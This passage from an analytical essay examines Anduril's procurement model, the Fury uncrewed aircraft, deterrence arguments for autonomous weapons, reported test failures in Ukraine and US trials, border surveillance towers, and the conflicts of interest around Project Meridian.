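Under the fixed fee, the supplier neither gains nor loses directly from an overrun, and the government pays the extra $50 million. The supplier can also expect a larger fee next time if everyone has got used to expensive missiles. So Schimpf is right that suppliers have little incentive to save money, but he exaggerates their incentive to waste it.

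The case for cost-plus is that nobody knows what a new weapon will cost. A supplier facing a possible $42 million loss may refuse the job, add a large margin or cut corners. Schimpf says the established contractors now refuse fixed-price programmes, but Mathews (2026) says such deals have long been standard for them. Both can be partly right, because contractors often accept a fixed price for producing a weapon they already know how to build but resist one for developing a new weapon.

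Schimpf's own example shows the limits of fixed prices. He contrasted Boeing's troubled Starliner spacecraft with SpaceX's successful one and said SpaceX had received a third of the money. NASA gave both companies fixed-price contracts in 2014, worth $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX, so SpaceX received about 60 per cent as much. The fixed price made Boeing absorb about $2 billion in losses but didn't make Starliner work.

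### Anduril's alternative and its risks

Anduril prefers to pay for development itself and sell the finished product. "We don't make any money until it actually works," Schimpf said. Roadrunner, a small jet-powered interceptor that can land and fly again if it does not attack, began this way. Schimpf told Lux Capital that the company had little to go on except one buyer who said he would take the first 50. Anduril went from no weapons programme to a weapon in service in just under two years.

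The Pentagon has moved in this direction. The Army's March 2026 contract with Anduril covers products the company already sells and replaces more than 120 separate procurement actions (U.S. Army, 2026).

The model moves the risk of failure from taxpayers to investors, but taxpayers can still end up bearing some of it. Anduril has to recover its development costs through its prices. It also has to guess what armed forces will want, and Altius, which it designed for launch from aircraft, did not suit Ukraine. Garfinkle reports that its factories could take decades to pay off. Schimpf concedes that Anduril depends on a few customers, and he told employees that part of the remedy was to win small deals that might grow. If one large customer cancelled, Anduril might have to close production lines that the Pentagon was counting on. If Anduril does very well, the Pentagon could come to depend on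 it as heavily as it now depends on the old contractors.

Schimpf also stands to gain from the reforms he proposes, which doesn't make him wrong but does mean he isn't a neutral judge of how much the Pentagon should spend on weapons like Anduril's. He told George that between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of the defence budget went to the types of things Anduril works on, and that 2 per cent would transform what was possible. Two per cent of the $1.5 trillion that the Trump administration requested for 2027 is $30 billion, about seven times the revenue Anduril expects this year.

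His other main proposal is to give the officials who run weapons programmes the money and authority to deliver, and to remove offices that "check the homework". He says ten times as many people can say no as are accountable for results. This sounds sensible for missile fuselages, but for autonomous weapons the people who can say no include the senior officials who review such weapons under the Pentagon's directive. Schimpf did not say whether he would keep those reviews.

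### Arsenal-1 and ordinary suppliers

Anduril is trying to solve the manufacturing problem with Arsenal-1, an Ohio factory it announced in January 2025. It planned to spend about $1 billion on some 5 million square feet of space. Schimpf told Lux Capital that nobody knows what Anduril will be making in ten years, so the factory must be able to switch products and update them every month instead of relying on machinery built for one weapon. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first Fury built in Ohio had left the production line by 31 July 2026.

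A flexible factory is only useful if the weapons are easy to build. Anduril makes the outer body of Barracuda, its low-cost cruise missile, with the hot-press process used for acrylic bathtubs, and moulds the fuel tank like a plastic toy. Schimpf says this cuts the tools and assembly time by about 95 per cent. It also lets Anduril use many more suppliers. He argues that if Anduril normally uses 5 per cent of a supplier's capacity, it could get 20 times as much in a war.

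The arithmetic is right if the supplier drops every other customer. But a missile also needs an engine, a warhead and guidance electronics, and bathtub makers can't supply those. If engine production can only double, missile production can only double too, even if there are plenty of fuselages.

Some of the bottlenecks are in China. At Aspen, Schimpf said Anduril was trying to secure germanium, a metal used in the lenses of thermal cameras, years in advance. China began requiring licences for germanium exports in 2023. Schimpf also worried about rare earth magnets, which go into electric motors, and about suppliers of copper film. A force of many small weapons could make dependence on China worse, since 10,000 drones need far more motors and cameras than one destroyer. Buying early gives Anduril some protection, but the US supply grows only if somebody opens new mines, refineries or recycling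 plants.

### Fury as a test

Fury is the best test of whether Anduril can deliver what Schimpf describes. It is a collaborative combat aircraft, one of the uncrewed jets the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build prototypes in April 2024, over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Fury first flew in October 2025. Both companies won production contracts on 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 aircraft from the two companies by the end of the decade, and eventually about 1,000 of various types.

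In a statement reprinted in COTS Journal's *Anduril Wins Production Contract for U.S. Air Force CCA Program* (2026), Anduril calls this the fastest path from prototype to production for a fighter in more than 50 years. Twenty-six months is fast, but work on the design began earlier at Blue Force Technologies, which Anduril bought in 2023. The Air Force also paid for some of the development, so Anduril did not build Fury entirely with its own money before finding a buyer.

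Fury is not very cheap either. The Air Force keeps the exact price secret but says each aircraft costs no more than about a third as much as an F-35 fighter, or roughly $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. At that price, 150 aircraft would cost $4.5 billion, and Schimpf's 200,000 things would cost $6 trillion. The Air Force can buy about three Furies for the price of one F-35, which is useful but far from enough to overwhelm an enemy with numbers. Anduril says its line can already make up to 150 a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. That is about as many as the Air Force plans to buy from both companies by 2030, so orders will limit production more than factory capacity will.

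The aircraft is meant to fly itself and carry out strikes, reconnaissance or jamming with minimal direction from the pilots it accompanies. A pilot might send it ahead to search an area, and its software would control its route, speed and sensors. The announcement does not specify who would authorise it to fire. The Air Force calls these aircraft "semi-autonomous". If the term is used as in the Pentagon's directive, a person must select the targets, though not necessarily approve each shot. But the announcement also uses the term to describe how the aircraft flies, and that use implies nothing about weapons.

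Much depends on the software, which the Air Force is buying separately. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing to supply it, and the Air Force plans to choose a main provider by summer 2027. Fury could therefore be used in combat with a rival's software making the decisions that Schimpf has spent years developing Lattice to make. That would be a setback for Anduril, but it would reduce the Pentagon's dependence on one company.

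Fury had flown alongside F-35s by September 2026, but Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating as a team (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). The company has therefore shown that it can build the aircraft quickly, but not yet how well it fights alongside crewed aircraft.

### Easier to defend, easier to start

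Schimpf believes these weapons would prevent wars. He wants an enemy to find the outcome "so uncertain" and victory so hard that it does not try, and he told George that being able to sustain a long war is one of the best deterrents. He also thinks autonomy deters enemies by reducing the United States' "political cost of engaging", because it could fight without risking its own troops or arm allies to defend themselves.

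Uncrewed weapons could deter an invasion by making it politically easier for the United States to fight. Suppose a government values a successful invasion at 10 if the United States stays out, and expects to lose 10 if the United States fights. If it thinks Americans dread casualties and puts the chance of their fighting at 40 per cent, it expects to gain 2 on average, so it invades. If uncrewed weapons lead it to raise that estimate to 70 per cent, it expects to lose 4 on average, so it does not invade.

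But autonomous weapons also make it less politically damaging for the United States to start a war. For example, a president who expects a benefit of 3 from a strike will not order it if the political damage is 5, but may if it is 2. Schimpf's argument works only if leaders use this new freedom mainly to defend others, and the weapons cannot ensure that. If China builds similar weapons, as he expects, its leaders may also face less political damage from starting a war.

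Research on drones gives some support to both sides. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, notes in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that most scholars expect drones to make leaders more willing to start conflicts, because no crew is at risk. To test what happens once a crisis has begun, he ran crisis games with national security professionals in which the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and checked the results with a survey experiment. Players who lost a drone showed more restraint than those who lost a crewed aircraft. Drones may therefore make a first clash more likely but reduce the chance that it grows into a wider war, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

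Those drones had remote pilots. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran a game with autonomous systems for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), and the machines' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game can show how this could happen but not how often it would. Still, the result directly challenges Schimpf's claim that autonomy stabilizes, because he values these systems partly for their speed.

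Schimpf's own account of the Iran war raises another difficulty for his theory. At Aspen he said that drones had made it cheaper than ever to strike refineries, data centres and shipping, and the Strait of Hormuz was still blocked. In that case, cheap weapons made attacking more attractive. His theory is more convincing for an invasion, where the attacker has to move ships and troops past the defender's weapons, than for a campaign of economic damage, where only a few drones have to get through.

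Fury would probably do less than most of Anduril's weapons to make fighting politically easier, because the Air Force plans to send it into combat beside crewed fighters, whose pilots could still be killed.

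## How Anduril's weapons have performed and how Schimpf answers critics

Schimpf's case for large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons depends on those weapons working. Armed forces rarely publish how well their weapons perform, so most of the public evidence comes from journalists, unnamed insiders and Anduril itself. The most damaging evidence is about how Anduril's weapons have performed in Ukraine.

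### Ghost and Altius in Ukraine

Early in the full-scale war, Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghosts, reconnaissance drones that look like miniature helicopters. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* (November 2025) draws on accounts from over a dozen people, including former Anduril employees, military officials and people who handle drones at the front. Four said the first Ghosts struggled against Russian electronic warfare, which includes jamming radio links and satellite navigation. One said the company had misunderstood how jamming and terrain could disrupt a flight plan. Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time and that Ghost X, an improved model delivered in December 2023, had fixed the problems.

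In 2023, Anduril also sent Ukraine about 100 Altius drones, which launch from tubes and can carry explosives. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024 because they often lost communications and failed to hit their targets, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril denies that its weapons failed. It told Reuters that they had "proven effective against a large number of high-value enemy assets", and Luckey said Altius had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing secrecy laws.

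Not all of Ukraine gave up on Altius. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract to send more of the drones, and its defence ministry later said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with them. The ministry was defending its own purchase, so its statement is weak evidence of quality, but it is decent evidence that somebody in Ukraine still wanted them. Anduril also told Garfinkle that Ukraine continues to use Altius.

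Schimpf was more candid than his company, admitting to Garfinkle in May 2026 that Altius had not matched Ukraine's needs. He said it suited US forces, who usually fight far from their bases and can launch it from aircraft, but Ukraine needed something cheap that it could launch from the ground and build in bulk. If the war started a year from then, he said, Anduril would send its Barracuda missile first.

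That explains why Altius was a poor fit, but not why it lost its links and missed. Cost does matter, though. Anduril has said that jamming left many drones in Ukraine with hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent, so each hit takes seven to ten drones. An army can afford that if a drone costs $500. In 2024 the United States approved the sale of up to 291 Altius drones to Taiwan for an estimated $300 million, including support, or about $1 million each. At that price and hit rate, each hit would cost $7 million to $10 million.

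### The test failures of 2025

The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (27 November 2025) reported a series of failures in testing. The most serious happened in May 2025, when the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats. According to the passage reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, boats relying on Lattice rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a hazard to other vessels. Crews were towing them to shore until 9 a.m. the next day. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

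Anduril confirmed that a software fault had disabled the boats and said it fixed the fault before testing resumed, as Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company also acknowledged that security reviews had found vulnerabilities in an early version of NGC2, a command-and-control platform it was testing, and said it corrected them within weeks.

Other failures were mechanical. In January 2025 a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the problem. That summer, a ground test damaged Fury's engine, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*, which defends the company, attributes the damage to a nail.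 Fury still flew that October.

The causes of two of the incidents are not public. In August 2025 a counter-drone test started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. According to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025), Luckey called the criticism absurd. He said that the fire covered 0.0002 per cent of the test site and that Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, has over 200 fires a year. His percentage implies a site of about 11 million acres, a sixth of Oregon, so he was probably counting airspace. The comparison with Camp Pendleton is better, because live weapons do start fires.

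In November, an Air Force plane released an Altius over Florida and it nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. In its response, Anduril explained a software problem with the launch tube in another Altius trial, but not why these two fell.

### Which failures bear on autonomy

Jamming and software faults matter more to the argument over autonomous weapons than mechanical failures do, because they can undermine the limits a commander sets. A broken rotor or a nail in an engine can also kill somebody, but that can happen with a crewed aircraft too.

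Suppose she allows a drone to attack military vehicles within a square 5 km across. Jamming blocks satellite navigation, so the drone estimates its position from its speed and heading, with an error of 3 per cent of the distance flown. After 60 km, its estimate could be off by 1.8 km, so it might hit a vehicle well outside the square while its log records the target as inside. If jamming has also cut the radio link, nobody can call off the attack.

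The idling boats are harder to judge. Stopping is often the safest response when a machine malfunctions, and a boat that idles is much better than one that keeps going at speed. But these boats had also stopped accepting inputs, and they ran the same software. Unlike mechanical faults, which tend to disable machines one at a time, a bad configuration can disable a whole fleet at once. That is a problem for Schimpf's idea of overwhelming an enemy with 200,000 things, because large numbers give little protection against a shared fault.

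None of these accounts describes an Anduril weapon attacking the wrong target. The weapons fell, stopped or missed.

### Combat results from the Iran war

Anduril's counter-drone systems should have a better record, because several countries have relied on them since the Iran war began. Briefly's *Anduril's president says the firm is a 'heavy' participant* reports that in the war's fourth week Matthew Steckman, the company's president, said the systems were among the principal defences against Iran's Shahed drones in the Middle East. His statement is evidence that the systems were in use, but not of how many drones they stopped.

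There is one report of a specific success. US Northern Command said it had thwarted a drone threat over a "strategic" installation hours into the war, and Robotics Press' *U.S. Northern Command says it thwarted a drone threat* credits Anduril equipment. The site is anonymous, and one interception is little evidence of how a system would cope with ten drones at once.

On 5 June 2026, the US government approved an estimated $1.98 billion sale of Anduril counter-drone equipment to Kuwait, Binnie reports in *US approves Anduril C-UAS sale to Kuwait*. The sale includes Roadrunner interceptors, jammers, Sentry towers and Lattice. Stassis (2026) reports in *US approves Kuwait request to buy nearly $2 billion of counter-drone platforms* that Iran had recently struck Kuwait. Kuwait may have requested the equipment because it had seen good results that are still secret, or because it needed whatever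 it could get quickly.

Even good results could be misleading, because Anduril sends its own staff to help protect threatened bases, and soldiers might do worse without them. Schimpf told Garfinkle that time will tell what the war means for Anduril's technology.

### Failure as a way of improving

Anduril's main defence is that it makes better products by failing in tests. In its published response, the company said that more than 200 engineers carry out thousands of tests a year and that "we do fail … a lot". Schimpf likewise told Garfinkle that this technology "takes some iteration" and that even then it may work only for a while.

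Testing to failure has good precedent. Madeline Hart, who co-wrote a book with Palantir's chief technology officer, argues that it helped the United States build better weapons than the Soviet Union. Corona, the first US spy satellite programme, failed about a dozen times before it first returned film in 1960, then became one of the most valuable intelligence sources of the Cold War. Ghost X also seems to have improved. The Army division that took part in the exercise in Germany said the drone performed strongly in several climates, though units wanted better power management in extreme cold.

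But the soldiers in Ukraine were relying on the drones, not testing them. Anduril also hasn't published failure rates, which makes the reported failures hard to judge, since twenty would be unremarkable in 2,000 flights but terrible in 40. The company says Altius has flown more than 2,000 hours but doesn't say how those flights went, and Reuters could not determine how many had failed.

The argument doesn't address problems in Anduril's factories either. WIRED interviewed 37 current and former workers, who described safety concerns and production problems, including an accident with an igniter. Anduril declined to respond to the details but said some of the claims were inaccurate or misleading.

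Constantly improving a weapon also makes it harder to certify. If a weapon chooses no wrong target in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 1 per cent. Prior said Anduril's teams "push software updates in real time". An update that changes how the weapon recognises targets could introduce new errors, so testers would have to repeat at least some of those trials. For the same reason, the Pentagon's directive requires a new review after a substantial change.

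### Rivals who "fight dirty" and the F-35

In December 2025, Semafor asked Schimpf about the bad news, and he blamed the established contractors. He said they were going to "fight dirty", as they had against SpaceX, and called this the right response for them. He may well be right about their motives. Rivals lose money when Anduril wins contracts, and they could have helped reporters find its failures while keeping quiet about their own.

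Whatever a rival's motive, the evidence included an Air Force test summary and a report by four sailors, and Anduril confirmed several of the incidents. Semafor reported, citing one person who heard him, that Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg had wondered aloud whether Anduril was "a real company" or only made "toys".

Schimpf's other reply is that older programmes failed too. He pointed Garfinkle to the long-delayed F-35 fighter and to aircraft carriers that cost well over $10 billion each and still have technical problems. This is a fair answer to anyone who would cancel Anduril's contracts over a few crashes, because the Pentagon has forgiven much worse. But Anduril's pitch is that it does better than the companies that built those weapons. The comparison also doesn't show whether an autonomous weapon will stay within its limits, because a pilot decides what an F-35 attacks.

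### "Unproven systems" and the offer to sell now

Schimpf said in his 2023 Senate statement that he was not calling for "fielding unproven systems". But he told Garfinkle that he always asks customers whether they want a product "where it's at" or would rather wait another year, and that they almost always choose to take it now.

The two statements are consistent if the early product already does a narrower job reliably. Suppose a counter-drone system stops small quadcopters but can't yet stop anything larger. A base that faces only small quadcopters can sensibly buy it today and get the ability to stop larger drones next year.

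They conflict if the system's reliability is unknown. Suppose instead that it can engage any drone, but nobody knows how often it mistakes a helicopter for one. A commander who accepts it is fielding an unproven system, even if Anduril has told her everything it knows, and she is exposing helicopter crews to a risk they never agreed to take.

In its published response, Anduril praised "an 85 percent solution" available now over a perfect one that arrives too late. That could mean a weapon with 85 per cent of its planned features or one that works 85 per cent of the time. The Altius drone in Ukraine looks more like the second, since jamming at the front forced Anduril to reassess its designs. Waiting would have had drawbacks too, because Ukraine was short of weapons and a drone that often misses may be better than none.

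The offer is therefore reasonable for a reconnaissance drone, because the customer takes most of the loss if it crashes. It is much harder to defend for a weapon that selects its own targets, because its mistakes harm other people. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing before it fields such a weapon, so an American officer shouldn't be able to accept the offer immediately. Foreign customers may have no such rule. Schimpf does not seem to have said whether there is anything he would refuse to sell early.

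### Sentry towers on the border

Civil liberties groups object to surveillance by the Sentry towers. In a July 2026 post, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote that the government plans to nearly triple the number of border surveillance towers, to 2,300 by 2034. EFF called the network "indiscriminately trained on towns, school playgrounds, backyards, and vehicles". The post covers several manufacturers' towers and does not name Anduril. EFF has also traced a long series of failed border systems, beginning with one launched in 1997 that led to few apprehensions.

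The Department of Homeland Security takes a narrower view of the privacy risk. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that the department does not treat autonomous towers as a "rights-impacting" use of AI, because it distinguishes technology that detects movement from technology that uses biometrics to identify or track individuals. This distinction does not address the privacy concerns of people whose gardens are on camera.

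Other critics say the towers miss people who need help. O'Donnell and Guo (2026), in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, compared the locations of nearly 600 towers with nearly 4,000 places where searchers had found human remains. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), they found that more than 1,050 people had died within a tower's advertised range since 2015, including more than 110 near Anduril's towers. One was José Morales Bernal, who died of exposure in New Mexico in April 2024, 360 feet from the nearest tower and within range of three Anduril towers. Landfill employees had spotted him before the Border Patrol did.

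A death within a tower's range doesn't prove that the tower failed, because hills can block its view and agents said they were too stretched to answer every alert. But agents and officials also described software that mistook groups of people for cattle.

Anduril replied that Customs and Border Protection operates the towers after receiving them, and that an incident nearby does not mean a tower missed a detection. The first point resembles Schimpf's rule for weapons, that whoever uses the system answers for the result, and it has the same weakness. If the software labels a group of people as cattle, the agent may never get an alert and so has no decision to answer for.

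These replies all came from other people. Schimpf led the work on the first tower but does not seem to have responded publicly to either criticism.

### Luckey and Project Meridian

At the end of September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future weapons and battlefields. Luckey is leading it with Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. In *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, McQue and Bowman (2026) point out that Anduril and Musk's SpaceX could benefit from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons.

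Terrill (2026) reports in *Anduril's Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles* that Hegseth said the project was "not about developing new strategies or new policies" but about identifying "capabilities we must master". This does little to answer the concern, because a weapons company would want to influence a list of capabilities.

Days before the announcement, Luckey said in an interview that the United States needed missiles that car factories could make and a network in which every sensor could serve every weapon. The first idea closely resembles Anduril's pitch for Barracuda, and the second resembles its pitch for Lattice. It would be hard for him to recommend them without helping Anduril, though he may sincerely believe in both, since founders often build what they think the world needs, and both may be good ideas. The Pentagon could reduce the conflict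 of interest by publishing the study's evidence and having people with no stake in either company decide what to buy.

Schimpf does not seem to have commented on the project.
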